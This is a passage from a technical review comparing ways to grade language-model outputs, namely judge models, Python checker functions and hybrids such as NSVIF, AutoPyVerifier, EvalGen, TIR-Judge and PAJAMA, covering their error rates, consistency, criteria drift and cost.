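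The labelled violations should include some from each model that the developer wants to compare. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a judge's error rates on one model's outputs hold for another's. A developer could collect violations faster from a weaker model, but those violations may be more obvious and so easier to catch.

The two kinds of error also distort a model's reported pass rate. Write θ for the true share of good outputs, *a* for the false pass rate and *b* for the false fail rate. The expected share of outputs that the evaluator passes is

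*p* = θ(1 − *b*) + (1 − θ)*a*

With the lenient evaluator, a model that gets 90% of its outputs right has a measured pass rate of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 98%. A better model that gets 95% right scores 99%, so a real improvement of five points looks like one point. Lee and colleagues correct for this by solving the equation for θ:

θ = (*p* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

For the first model, this gives (0.98 − 0.8) / 0.2 = 90%, the correct rate. But dividing by 0.2 multiplies any error in *p* by five, and the developer has only a limited number of labels for estimating *a* and *b*. Even with a better evaluator, with a false pass rate of 30% and a false fail rate of 10%, the developer may need about 200 labels to get an interval narrower than 10 points. The correction also fixes only the overall pass rate, so if the developer uses the evaluator to filter outputs, the violations it misses will remain.

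### Repeating the judge's runs

Running a judge model once per output may not be enough. Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority for the same pair. The rate varied widely between pairs. About 30% of them got the same verdict every time, but for 28%, more than a fifth of the verdicts differed from the majority. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words, reduced the variation but didn't eliminate it.

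These figures are probably higher than a developer would see when grading against a requirement. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality and varied the order of the two responses, and order alone can change a verdict. The judges were also small, older models. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more consistent in the repeated judgements described earlier.

Consistency can also vary by check. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 scored the coherence of summaries quite consistently over three runs but scored fluency very inconsistently. A developer who repeats only the easiest check could misjudge how consistent the whole plan is.

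Repeated runs also can't show whether the verdicts are right. Yagubyan found that the majority verdict needed an average of 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50 runs. But if the judge misreads the criterion, all 50 may share the mistake. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested this with student essays. Nine of twelve judges gave reliable scores with a single run, and the other three needed two. But on three of the four essay sets, even the best judge matched human scores no more closely than two trained raters matched each other.

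The pattern of errors can help a developer decide what to fix. If repeated verdicts on the same output vary, the relevant step may be too vague. If the verdicts are consistent but differ from the human label, the judge and the labeller are probably applying different standards. A clearer definition might resolve that difference, which more runs won't do.

### AutoPyVerifier: searching for better code

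With labelled outputs, a program can do some of the revising automatically. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka published AutoPyVerifier in April 2026. It searches for a small set of Python checks that together predict whether an output is right:

1. A model reads the task and some labelled outputs and writes several sets of checks. Normally, an output has to pass every check in a set.
2. The search picks a promising set to improve.
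3. The model reads the code with up to ten false passes and ten false fails, and works out what is wrong with it.
4. In another call, it writes up to three revised sets, which the program scores against the labels.
5. After 20 rounds of steps 2 to 4, the search returns the set with the best score.

In the second step, the search chooses the set *V* with the highest value of

F1(*V*) + α√(log(1 + *T*) / (1 + *t*)) − β|*V*| + γ*B*

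F1 measures how well the set's verdicts match the labels. The second term favours sets that the search has rarely revised. In that term, *t* is the number of times the search has picked this set and *T* is the total for all sets. The third term penalises a set for each check it contains. *B* is 1 if the set gives the correct verdict on more than half of the right outputs and more than half of the wrong ones, and 0 otherwise. The weights α, β and γ vary by task.

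These sets aren't quite evaluator functions, because a model fills in some of the information that the code reads. For example, GPT-5.4's best set for AIME, a mathematics competition, compares the output's answer with a "reference answer". It is unclear whether that answer came from the benchmark or from the model solving the problem itself, so a developer without an answer key couldn't count on the same score.

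The next table shows F1 scores out of 100 on Pyatkin et al.'s version of IFBench. The search used outputs from GPT-4.1. The last column shows the finished checks' scores on outputs from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

| Model writing the checks | First draft | After the search | Other model's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5 | 42.6 | 37.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 25.7 | 39.5 | 41.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.4 | 81.5 | 79.5 |
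| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41.1 | 51.7 | 41.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.5 | 59.1 | 63.1 |

The first drafts were poor, and the search improved all of them. But one score, 39.5, appears twice, and it is exactly what a program that rejects every output would get. GPT-4.1 got 104 of the 300 outputs right and 196 wrong. If F1 is the average of one score for the right outputs and one for the wrong outputs, rejecting everything gives

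½ × (0 + 2 × 196 / (300 + 196)) = 39.5%

Accepting everything gives 104 / 404 = 25.7%, the same score as GPT-5.4 mini's first draft. So its apparent gain of 13.8 points probably came from replacing a set that accepted everything with one that rejected everything, and neither would be useful.

The paper doesn't say that it averages F1 this way, but the same formula explains repeated scores on other benchmarks. An evaluator that rejects every output would score 38.8 on AIME, as three models' first drafts did, and 27.7 on ComplexFuncBench, a test of function calling, as two models did. By this standard, GPT-5.4's 42.6 on IFBench is barely better than rejecting everything, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's 81.5 is a success.

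The function calling test on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's 240 outputs probably included only about three correct ones, too few to show whether checks transfer to another model's outputs. GPT-5.4's checks rose from 30.1 to 85.1 during the search, then scored 49.7 on this test, the same as its first draft. The first drafts of three other models also scored 49.7, and two of those had scores on GPT-4.1's outputs that match rejecting everything. Rejecting everything would score 49.7 on the new test if about 237 of the 240 outputs were wrong.

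Gemini 3.1 Pro's 79.5 on IFBench is better evidence, although the second model was answering the same 300 prompts. The best set recognises instructions by matching their wording to more than 30 patterns, such as "at least (a number) unique words", so it wouldn't recognise "use no fewer than 50 different words". The paper therefore shows that the code can grade another model's answers to familiar prompts, but not that it can grade answers to new prompts.

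The scores after the search are also optimistic because they use the same labels that guided the search, and each is the best result from several settings of the weights. This effect can be large. In ExecJudges, revising the programs reduced errors on the labelled passages but hardly changed agreement on other passages. A developer using AutoPyVerifier should keep some prompts and all their outputs out of the search.

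### EvalGen: choosing evaluators from a person's grades

An earlier system used human grades to choose between evaluators instead of revising them. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues built this system, EvalGen, for developers testing a prompt (*Who Validates the Validators?*, 2024). GPT-4 suggests criteria, and the developer edits them and decides whether code or a judge model should check each one. GPT-4 then writes several versions of each check, as either Python functions or judge prompts. Meanwhile, the developer marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the version of each check that best matches these grades.

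The matching score combines the share of bad outputs that the checks catch, *C*, with the share of good outputs that they wrongly fail, *F*:

alignment = 2 × *C* × (1 − *F*) / (*C* + 1 − *F*)

This is close to zero if the checks pass nearly everything or fail nearly everything, so a constant verdict can't score well.

Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an automatic system that doesn't ask the user about criteria. SPADE received all the labels, while EvalGen received only 16 per task. On product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of bad outputs and SPADE's nine caught 49%, and each system wrongly failed 39% of good ones. On summaries of medical calls, each caught only 33% of bad outputs and wrongly failed 10% of good ones. EvalGen needed fewer checks, but neither system produced an evaluator most developers would want to rely on.

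Nine practitioners then tried EvalGen on a task of extracting the names of well-known people and organisations from tweets. They were asked on a scale of 1 to 7 whether the checks matched their grades, and their answers ranged from 1 to 6, with an average of 3.8. One reason for the low ratings was that all the versions of a check could be based on the same misreading of what the participant wanted. One participant didn't want "Nike" extracted from "#Nike", while another was happy with "Nike" without the hash sign. Both got code that looked for a hash sign, which suited only the second participant. More grades couldn't have helped the first, because EvalGen had no better version to choose.

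The participants found judge prompts harder to trust than code, mainly because code was easier to edit. Several also wanted to check the Python themselves instead of leaving the choice to EvalGen. Results from Kaufman and colleagues suggest that these participants would have missed many of the mistakes.

### When grading changes the criteria

The best-known finding from the EvalGen study is what Shankar and colleagues call "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs also changes their criteria. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing the outputs, they wanted to require only that most were.

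Chopra and colleagues saw something similar in 2026, when the practitioners in their study worked out their criteria gradually while looking at scored examples. Some of the same researchers worked on both studies. Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely define the criteria before looking at outputs.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also reports that people changed their criteria after seeing outputs, but asks whether the changes improved the criteria or just fitted them to those examples. Both seem to happen. The tweet about Nike raised a question the requirement hadn't settled, and answering it improved the criterion. Changing "all" to "most" looks more like lowering the standard to suit the model. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the person would make the same change after seeing another model's outputs.

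Drift affects functions and plans differently. A function written before anyone has looked at outputs keeps applying the original interpretation after the developer has changed their mind, but the old rule stays in the code, where the developer can find and replace it. If a judge writes a new plan for every output, its criteria can change without anyone deciding to change them, and there is no guarantee that any of the plans match what the developer now wants.

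The developer should therefore be free to change the criteria during the first round of labelling, but should keep them fixed afterwards. They can write down each change, relabel the outputs it affects, and only then finish the function or plan. They should label the final set by the finished criteria, because otherwise some apparent evaluator errors will only reflect the old criteria. A new model may produce outputs that raise new questions, so the developer should label a fresh sample when the model changes.

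Attune, a scoring tool by Chopra and colleagues, lets users add their own scores to examples as they go and tracks how closely its scores match theirs after each change to the rules. If users also change the rules to fit those examples, the match will be closer than it would be on new outputs, so they still need a final set of examples that they haven't used to adjust the rules.

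## Combining plans, code and judge calls

A hybrid evaluator, which uses code for some checks and a judge model for others, has to combine the separate verdicts into one. Su and colleagues published one such system, NSVIF, in January 2026, along with VIFBench, the set of 820 labelled outputs described earlier. In NSVIF, the model writes a plan for each check, which then serves as the specification for the code.

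### One requirement, step by step

One instruction in VIFBench asks for a text on the benefits of agile project management, a way of running projects in short cycles. The text must have a pessimistic tone, contain ten listed keywords and run to about 540 words, give or take 10, not counting headings. NSVIF grades an output in six steps:

1. A model lists the constraints. Here there are four: topic (*T*), tone (*P*), keywords (*K*) and length (*L*).
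2. It writes a logical formula for how they combine. This output has to satisfy all four, so the formula is *T* ∧ *P* ∧ *K* ∧ *L*, where ∧ means "and".
3. It classifies each constraint. Keywords and length are hard checks, while topic and tone are semantic.
4. It writes a checking plan for each constraint, covering what the checker receives, what it returns and how it should behave.
5. It turns each plan into either a Python program or a short yes/no question for a judge model, and the system runs it. If a program crashes, the model gets three attempts to repair it before a judge model takes over the check.
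6. A logic solver combines the results.

For the length, the plan might be to ignore lines that start with "#", count the words in the rest and accept anything from 530 to 550. The code could then look like this:

```python
def check_length(output):
    body = [l for l in output.splitlines() if not l.startswith("#")]
    count = sum(len(l.split()) for l in body)
    return 530 <= count <= 550
```

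The published output for this instruction has only 239 words, so it fails the length check. It passes the other three checks because it contains all ten keywords and is gloomy enough about agile.

The plan makes the code easier to review, because a reader who sees 530 and 550 in the plan can look for them in the program. However, the model sees the output while it writes both, which Saha and colleagues avoided in EvalPlanner's training data. NSVIF also writes a new plan and program for every output, so its programs aren't reusable evaluator functions. With GPT-4.1, it used about 160,000 input tokens per output, compared with about 1,000 for a plain judge.

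### What the logic solver does

NSVIF uses a solver called Z3, which takes a list of logical statements and looks for values that make all of them true at once. It returns "sat" (satisfiable) if it finds some and "unsat" if none exist. For example, "*x* is above 3" and "*x* is below 5" give "sat", but changing the second statement to "*x* is below 2" gives "unsat".

NSVIF represents each constraint as a variable that is either true or false. The solver receives the formula *T* ∧ *P* ∧ *K* ∧ *L* and the result of each check, such as "*L* is false". The formula requires *L* to be true, so this result contradicts it and the output fails. Every variable has a known value by this stage, so the Python expression `topic and tone and keywords and length` would give the same verdict.

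The plain expression may even be safer, because the published prompt for the solver step seems to contain a mistake. It instructs the model to set every variable to true first and then add the actual results. In ordinary code the second value would replace the first, but a solver keeps both statements. Suppose a reply may be in French or Spanish, and it is in French:

```python
solver.add(french == True)     # starting values
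solver.add(spanish == True)
solver.add(french == True)     # results of the checks
solver.add(spanish == False)
solver.add(Or(french, spanish))
```

`spanish` can't be both true and false, so the solver returns "unsat" and a correct reply fails. Conditions cause the same problem. For example, a requirement might say that a reply must offer store credit if an order is more than 30 days old. For a newer order, the variable for the order's age is false, so the reply fails whatever it contains. A model that follows the prompt exactly can therefore grade only requirements whose checks must all pass, unless it treats the whole "or" or "if" as a single check. This problem probably wouldn't show up on VIFBench, because its instructions appear to be simple lists of constraints.

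Before grading starts, a solver could also find requirements that no output can meet, such as "at least 200 words" together with "at most 150 words". Su and colleagues warn that an impossible instruction could lead to endless retries. To detect the conflict between these two limits, the solver would need a variable for the word count. NSVIF gives it only two separate true-or-false variables, one for each limit, and nothing in the logic prevents both from being true.

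Some relations between checks depend on meaning, so a formula isn't enough. *ANCHOR* (2026), a test of how well coding agents follow developers' instructions, uses a judge model when one step must follow another or one constraint takes priority over another.

### The outputs in VIFBench

Su and colleagues built each instruction from 2 to 10 constraints. The only semantic constraints are tone and topic, which they chose as the least subjective. The hard constraints include keywords, titles, word counts and sentence lengths.

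GPT-4.1 wrote the outputs. The researchers got valid ones by running programs that checked the hard constraints and sending GPT-4.1 the error messages until its output passed. They got invalid ones by removing a hard constraint from the instruction before GPT-4.1 saw it, so that the output would probably violate that constraint. They allowed five more attempts in each case. This produced 391 valid and 429 invalid outputs.

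VIFBench is a good test of whether an evaluator catches broken hard constraints, but a very weak test of whether it catches semantic violations, such as the wrong tone or topic. Every invalid output was meant to break a hard constraint, and any violation of tone or topic is accidental. An evaluator with perfect code for the hard constraints could therefore pass every output on tone and topic without reading it and still score close to 100%. The researchers checked the tone and topic labels on only a 10% sample.

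The hard constraints are also easier to code than most real ones, because the instructions explain what counts as a title, how much the length may vary and how to match keywords. Sometimes the stated rule is odd. One list of forbidden terms includes "pert", the name of a planning method, and the rule forbids that string anywhere, even inside another word. One published output breaks this rule because it contains "expertise", although it doesn't mention the method.

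### Five evaluators with the same model

Su and colleagues compared five ways of grading VIFBench with GPT-4.1. F1 here combines the share of accepted outputs that are valid with the share of valid outputs that the evaluator accepts.

| Evaluator | F1 (%) | Accuracy (%) | False passes (of 429) | False fails (of 391) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 69.1 | 57.4 | 347 | 2 |
| Optimised step-by-step prompt | 67.1 | 73.8 | 41 | 173 |
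| Debate between three roles | 78.9 | 78.4 | 117 | 60 |
| Solver with judge calls only | 84.0 | 84.1 | 81 | 49 |
| Full NSVIF | 94.8 | 95.0 | 23 | 18 |

The plain judge's F1 overstates how well it grades. An evaluator that passed everything would score 2 × 391 / (391 + 820) = 64.6%, only 4.5 points less.

The step-by-step prompt is the closest of the five to an evaluation plan. An algorithm called GEPA wrote it by repeatedly revising the prompt based on earlier results. The judge has to list the constraints, examine each one and fail the output if any isn't fully met. The prompt reduced false passes from 42.3% to 5.0% of all outputs but raised false fails from 0.2% to 21.1%, which means the judge rejected 44% of the valid outputs. Its accuracy rose by 16 points, but its F1 fell slightly.

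In a published example, the instruction asked for 520 to 540 words, and the output had 536. The judge added up its counts for each section and got 720. In case that total was wrong, it recounted line by line and got 653, so it failed the output. The opening sentence has 15 words, but the judge counted 17 the first time and 20 the second. Following a plan made the judge count instead of estimating, and a range this narrow leaves almost no room for error.

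In the debate, GPT-4.1 plays a literalist, a pragmatist and a sceptic, who must agree on a verdict. The debate gave a better balance of errors but still missed more than a quarter of the invalid outputs.

These results come about as close as the literature does to testing plans and code on one model, but they don't isolate the effect of code. Unlike the step-by-step prompt, full NSVIF makes separate calls for each constraint, runs code and uses a solver. The variant meant to use only judge calls wrote Python to check the keywords and titles in a published example. It also handled all the constraints in one call. The full system's 10.8-point lead over this variant therefore reflects both more code and more calls. Code for word counts probably accounts for much of the gain, since Su and colleagues report that the variant had particular trouble with them.

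The gain over a plain judge also varied by model. F1 rose from 71.6% to 94.8% with Qwen3-Max and from 71.2% to 93.2% with DeepSeek-V3.1, but only from 76.9% to 83.9% with DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model tested. DeepSeek-R1 was the best plain judge, so it had less room to improve, and within NSVIF it wrongly failed more outputs on tone or topic. These models date from 2024 or 2025, and the gain may be smaller with newer judges that count better.

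Code also did better in *OpenComputer* (2026), which tested AI agents that operate desktop software. Hard-coded checks matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while a judge model matched them on 95. Agreement on single checklist items was closer, at 97.3% for code and 92.2% for the judge, but one wrong item can change the verdict on a whole task. The comparison also favours code because the code could read the exact contents of a spreadsheet cell, while the judge had to work from partial evidence, such as screens on which mistakes were barely visible.

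### NSVIF's remaining errors

All 23 of NSVIF's false passes with GPT-4.1 came from copying errors. The prompt requires the model to write the output under evaluation into the checking program, and GPT-4.1 sometimes changed the text while copying it. The program correctly found that the altered text met the requirement, but the original output did not.

This should be easy to fix by having the program read the output from a file or receive it as an argument, as the pub function did, so that the model never has to copy it. One of the 18 false fails had the same cause. If the programs would have graded the original texts correctly, this fix would reduce the errors from 41 to 17 and raise the accuracy from 95.0% to 97.9%.

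Of the other false fails, 12 came from wrong judgements of tone or topic. In four, the model couldn't get its program to run, so the judge model took over and gave the wrong verdict. In the last one, the model added a constraint that wasn't in the instruction. The three repair attempts help only with programs that crash.

Even a low rate of semantic errors adds up when an output has to pass every check. The valid outputs had about 1.9 semantic checks each, or roughly 730 in total, and the judge wrongly failed twelve of these checks, or about 1.6%. If errors are independent, a valid output with ten semantic checks would have a 1 − 0.984¹⁰ ≈ 15% chance of failing at that rate. Most semantic checks are also harder than tone and topic. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested many frontier models on single criteria for research reports and coding tasks,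 and found that their verdicts were still noisy. A majority vote over several verdicts helped, but each extra vote helped less.

NSVIF can also make a weak model's grading worse. GPT-4o-mini's F1 was 66.6% as a plain judge but 37.3% with NSVIF. The model found all the constraints in 734 of the 820 instructions, but it put at least one constraint in the wrong group in 508. It often classified a constraint on the topic as a hard check and then wrote a keyword search for it, such as searching for "education" to check that a text was about technology in education.

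Although F1 fell, accuracy rose from 54.1% to 60.4%, so the result was better than F1 alone suggests. The published percentages work out to about 360 false passes and 16 false fails for the plain judge, and about 28 false passes and 295 false fails for NSVIF. A developer who mainly wants to keep violations out might prefer NSVIF's errors, but it rejects three quarters of valid outputs, so it isn't much use for anything else.

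A model can also use the verdict on each check to repair the output. Su and colleagues took nine instructions that GPT-4.1 had failed to follow and asked it to try again. When NSVIF's feedback identified the broken constraint, GPT-4.1 fixed all nine outputs in fewer than five rounds. When told only that an output had failed, it fixed five in fewer than three rounds and another in 11, but three were still failing after 15. The test was small, and the researchers used NSVIF itself to judge whether an output was fixed.

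### Checklist feedback: averaging code and judge

In NSVIF, either code or a judge model decides each check. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (July 2025) describes a method that uses both on the same check. A model turns an instruction into a list of yes/no questions and gives each an importance weight from 0 to 100. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then scores the output from 0 to 100 on each question 25 times, and the method averages the scores.

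The model also writes a program for a question, but only if it is certain that code can decide the answer exactly. The prompt recommends declining to write one about 95% of the time. In one of the prompt's examples, the question is whether a course plan includes two mid-term exams and a final. Code is unsuitable for this question because a plan can express these requirements in many ways.

The program's verdict *c*ⱼ counts as 0 or 100. With *m*ⱼ for the judge's mean score and *w*ⱼ for the weight, the score for question *j* and the total for the output are:

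*s*ⱼ = (*c*ⱼ + *m*ⱼ) / 2

*S* = Σ *w*ⱼ*s*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ

Questions without a program simply use *s*ⱼ = *m*ⱼ.

Suppose a reply must have fewer than 150 words but has 170. The code gives it 0, but the judge underestimates the length and gives it 90. The average is 45, but the judge's 90 is an error and should have no influence, because the reply failed the requirement.

On a single check, the error does little harm. A failing output can't average more than 50, since the code contributes 0, and a passing output can't average less than 50. A pass mark of 50 would recover the code's verdict in all but the extreme cases. The trouble starts when the method adds several checks together. Take two replies graded on length and tone with equal weights:

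- Reply A is too long, but the judge gives it 90 for length and 90 for tone.
- Reply B is short enough, but the judge gives it 30 for length and 60 for tone.

Reply A gets 45 for length and 67.5 overall. Reply B gets 65 for length and 62.5 overall, so reply A wins even though it breaks the length limit. If code alone decided the length, reply A would get 45 overall and reply B would get 80.

Averaging makes more sense when the code may be wrong, as it sometimes was in the paper despite its strict prompt. When the task was to translate a greeting into Spanish, the code gave 100 to a garbled response that mixed several languages, while the judge gave it 0. The judge was clearly right, and averaging reduced the undeserved score to 50.

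Even the prompt's example of an exact check is a proxy. To test whether a text contains Arabic, the program looks for characters from the Arabic script, which Persian and Urdu also use. It would be better to give such a check to the judge alone than to average the judge's verdict with a worse one from the program.

The available evidence doesn't settle whether the average is a good choice. The researchers trained a model on scores from code only, from the judge only and from both, then measured how often it satisfied all the constraints in a set of instructions. It did so 73.6% of the time with code only, 73.8% with the judge only and 75.3% with both, up from 71.4% before training. But on format constraints, where code should help most, the judge alone did better than the combination (68.7% to 64.0%). When the researchers started from a model without instruction training, leaving out the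 code gave the better result overall (55.3% to 51.7%). They didn't test using only the code's score wherever the code check is exact.

### Other ways to combine the verdicts

A hard check can also limit the total score. *Cowork-Gym* (2026), a system for building simulated office tasks for AI agents, takes a weighted combination of code and judge results but caps the total if the agent violates a "red-line" constraint. The table applies four rules to replies A and B. The cap of 40 and the pass mark of 50 for tone are illustrative.

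| Rule | Reply A (too long) | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Average code and judge on length, then average the checks | 67.5 | 62.5 |
| Code alone for length, judge alone for tone, then average | 45 | 80 |
| The same, with a cap of 40 if a hard check fails | 40 | 80 |
| Every check must pass | Fail | Pass |

The cap matters more as the number of checks grows. If a reply breaks the word limit but scores 90 on each of nine semantic checks, the second rule gives it 81. That may be a fair score if the limit is only a preference, but a developer who can't use a reply over 150 words needs the cap or the strict rule.

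Under both of these rules, an error in the program can also override the judge's score. If the program wrongly includes the company's standard 40-word signature in the word count, many good replies will fail, however highly the judge scores them.

Disagreements between the code and the judge can help find such faults. On a hard check, scores of 0 from the code and 90 from the judge can't both be right, so either the program has a bug or the judge is wrong. Averaging them to 45 hides the disagreement. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines three kinds of score by fixed rules and lists its failure to resolve severe disagreements as a limitation. A simple remedy is to store the separate verdicts and have a person read the cases where they differ most.

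Code and a judge model can also be useful together when neither is exact. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), a simple combination of generated tests and written criteria graded software changes better than either alone. Running a program may reveal a bug that a reader would miss, and a reader may notice that a change solves the wrong problem. Huang and colleagues instead run the evaluator programs first and call a judge model only when their results are uncertain.

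### TIR-Judge: a judge that runs code

In NSVIF, the prompts determine when the model writes code. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge model, TIR-Judge, to decide this for itself. TIR-Judge reasons in ordinary language, writes Python if it needs to, reads the result and continues reasoning. It can run code up to three times before it gives a verdict.

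In one example, two responses each had to be entirely in capital letters and contain the letter O at least 40 times. TIR-Judge first planned to check the capitals and count the Os, then wrote a few lines of code to do both. The program counted 58 and 60 Os and detected lower-case letters in response B, so TIR-Judge chose response A. Qwen3-8B, the model TIR-Judge was trained from, did the same task in text. It counted 23 and 20 Os, missed the lower-case letters, and chose response B for having more Os, although it had counted fewer in B.

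Xu and colleagues trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 26,000 preference examples. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat attempts that earn a high reward. The reward was

*R* = *R*_c × (0.1 + 0.9*q*)

*R*_c is 1 if the judge prefers the right response and 0 otherwise. *q* is 1 if the verdict has the required format and the code runs without errors and within the limit of three. A correct verdict therefore earns 1 if *q* is 1 and 0.1 if *q* is 0, and a wrong verdict earns 0. On questions of safety or general helpfulness, *q* is 1 only if the judge uses no code at all. This teaches the model when to use code, since it loses most of the reward if it writes code for these questions.

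The table gives judge accuracy on pairs of responses to IFEval instructions. In "single" grading, the judge scores each response separately and is right if the better one gets the higher score. In "pair" grading, it is given both and picks one. The ranges cover two versions of the training, one of which began with examples from a stronger model.

| Model and format | No code (%) | Code, no extra training (%) | TIR-Judge (%) |
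|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, single | 57.4 | 34.0 | 77.8–83.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, pair | 58.4 | 60.8 | 80.8–85.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, single | 55.2 | 49.8 | 78.9–79.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, pair | 60.7 | 62.3 | 83.6–84.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, single | 63.9 | 73.5 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, pair | 75.0 | 84.0 | – |

Access to code helped the small models very little until they were trained to use it. Qwen3-8B fell to 34.0% in single grading, probably partly because of ties, as in Peng and colleagues' pilot. The fall disappears when the model has to pick one of the two outputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, gained 9 to 10 points from code without special training.

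The Gemini rows are a more direct comparison than the one in VIFBench, because the same model grades the same responses with and without code. They also show how much the benefit depends on what is being checked. On Peng and colleagues' IFBench, which includes constraints on style and content, code raised Gemini's accuracy only from 51.6% to 53.0% in single grading and lowered it from 69.3% to 68.5% on pairs.

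The small models' gains come from training as well as code. To separate these effects, Xu and colleagues also trained a judge on the same data with code switched off. The judge with code was more accurate on reasoning and instruction following, while the text-only judge was slightly better on chat and safety. This fits the division of labour in Peng and colleagues' pilot.

A small judge with code can beat a much larger one without it on instruction following. On instruction-following tasks where the judge had to pick the best of several responses, one 8-billion-parameter version of TIR-Judge was right 58.1% of the time, compared with 41.9% for Claude Opus 4 without code. Claude was still better on average across all five types of task.

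TIR-Judge lacks some advantages of a function. It writes new code for each comparison, so nobody can review the code once and reuse it. The judge also gives the final verdict after reading the program's result, and that verdict can contradict the result. A developer who must strictly enforce a word limit should check it in a separate program.

### Co-Eval: measurements as evidence for the judge

A developer can also run existing programs first and give the judge the results. *Co-Eval* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a small fine-tuned Llama model to plan the grading. This model writes up to five criteria, with weights that add up to 10. For each criterion, the system selects up to three measures with matching descriptions from a library of about 50 ready-made ones, including readability formulas, code analysis tools and small specialised models. The judge model receives the scores from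 these measures, with an instruction to reason about them rather than simply follow them, and then scores each criterion. The system adds up the weighted scores.

The researchers tested this on short Python programs that three people had rated. Co-Eval raised Llama-3.1-70B's rank correlation with the human ratings from 0.453 to 0.547. The correlation was 0.489 without the library and 0.438 with randomly chosen measures, which is slightly lower than without Co-Eval. The measures therefore have to suit the criterion, but the matching can go wrong because it compares only descriptions.

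The measures also made the judge harder to mislead. Wu and colleagues lengthened responses and added deliberate errors to them. When Llama-3.1-70B graded several responses together, it ranked the longer, faulty version first 98% of the time. With Co-Eval, this fell to 14%, but it rose to 88% when they removed the measures.

Even a relevant measure can be only a proxy. In the paper's introductory example, three programs try to decode the hexadecimal string "4a4b4c" as text. Two produce errors when run. The third, `print(bytes.fromhex("4a4b4c"))`, runs without error and gets by far the highest score. But it prints `b'JKL'`, Python's notation for raw bytes, because it never decodes the bytes to text. The judge needed to compare the program's output with the task, but the measure covered only whether the program ran.

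## Grading many outputs: cost, consistency and bias

NSVIF, TIR-Judge and Co-Eval all call a model for every output they grade, so their cost grows with the number of outputs. The main cost of an evaluator function is writing it.

### The break-even point

Write *W* for the cost of writing the function and *c* for the judge's cost per output. Grading *n* outputs costs about *W* with the function, because running it costs almost nothing, and *nc* with the judge. The function is therefore cheaper when

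*n* > *W* / *c*

PAJAMA compares pairs of responses using programs written by a model. Huang and colleagues published the first version in June 2025, and *Codifying the Judge* describes a revised version from September 2026. In the revised version, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 programs for $7.21. Labelling 20,000 pairs from one dataset with GPT-4 would cost an estimated $363.97, or 1.8 cents per pair. The break-even point is therefore about 400 pairs (7.21 / 0.0182).

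GPT-4o wrote the first version's 52 programs for 5.3 cents, and a GPT-4o label cost about 0.3 cents, so that version broke even after only about 17 pairs. The price per program has since risen from 0.1 cents to 9 cents, probably because Opus costs more and the new prompt includes ten example pairs.

Neither figure for *W* includes human labels. The revised system uses up to 500 labelled pairs per dataset to choose and adjust its programs. These labels came from existing datasets, but a developer without existing labels might spend a minute on each pair, or more than eight hours for 500.

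Judge prices have also changed. The table assumes that a judge reads 1,000 tokens and writes 200 for each pair, and that the programs still cost $7.21. The GPT-4 price comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4* page, and the others are the standard prices OpenAI listed in autumn 2026.

| Judge | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost per pair | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $30 / $60 | $0.042 | 170 pairs |
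| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $0.020 | 360 pairs |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.004 | 1,800 pairs |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.0002 | 36,000 pairs |

The programs break even sooner if the judge writes more tokens per pair or has to be run repeatedly. If Sol reasoned at length and wrote 2,000 tokens per pair, the programs would break even after about 330 pairs. Yagubyan found that reaching a stable majority took 11 runs on average, which would lower PAJAMA's break-even point from 400 pairs to about 36. A developer who revises the criteria also has to pay for the judge to grade every output again, whereas an edited program can regrade them for almost nothing.

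### When each output has its own requirement

This calculation assumes that all *n* outputs can share the same function. Suppose instead that there are *m* requirements with *k* outputs each, and that every requirement needs its own function. The functions cost *mW* and the judge costs *mkc*. The number of requirements cancels out, so the functions are cheaper only when

*k* > *W* / *c*

If every output has its own requirement, *k* is 1, and writing a program saves money only if it costs less than writing a single verdict. This is unlikely, because the model has to read the requirement either way and a program is usually longer than a verdict. ExecJudges, which writes new programs for each query, saves money only when a query has hundreds of documents.

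A function that grades only a few outputs per test can still be used many times if it is reused over time. For example, a developer who tests every new version of a model on the same 500 requirements, with five outputs for each, will have used each requirement's function 200 times after 40 versions.

PAJAMA avoids the problem by writing programs that score general qualities such as readability, so one set works for any query and can grade a whole dataset. The programs also transfer fairly well between datasets. In *Codifying the Judge*, programs written for a different dataset lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points, although the system still used labels from the new dataset to select and adjust them.

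The disadvantage is that general programs aren't written for any particular requirement. A readability program won't check a 150-word limit unless its author wrote it to look for one in the query. PAJAMA's results are therefore evidence about grading overall quality cheaply, and only indirectly about grading against a requirement.

### How PAJAMA reaches a verdict

The revised version works in five steps:

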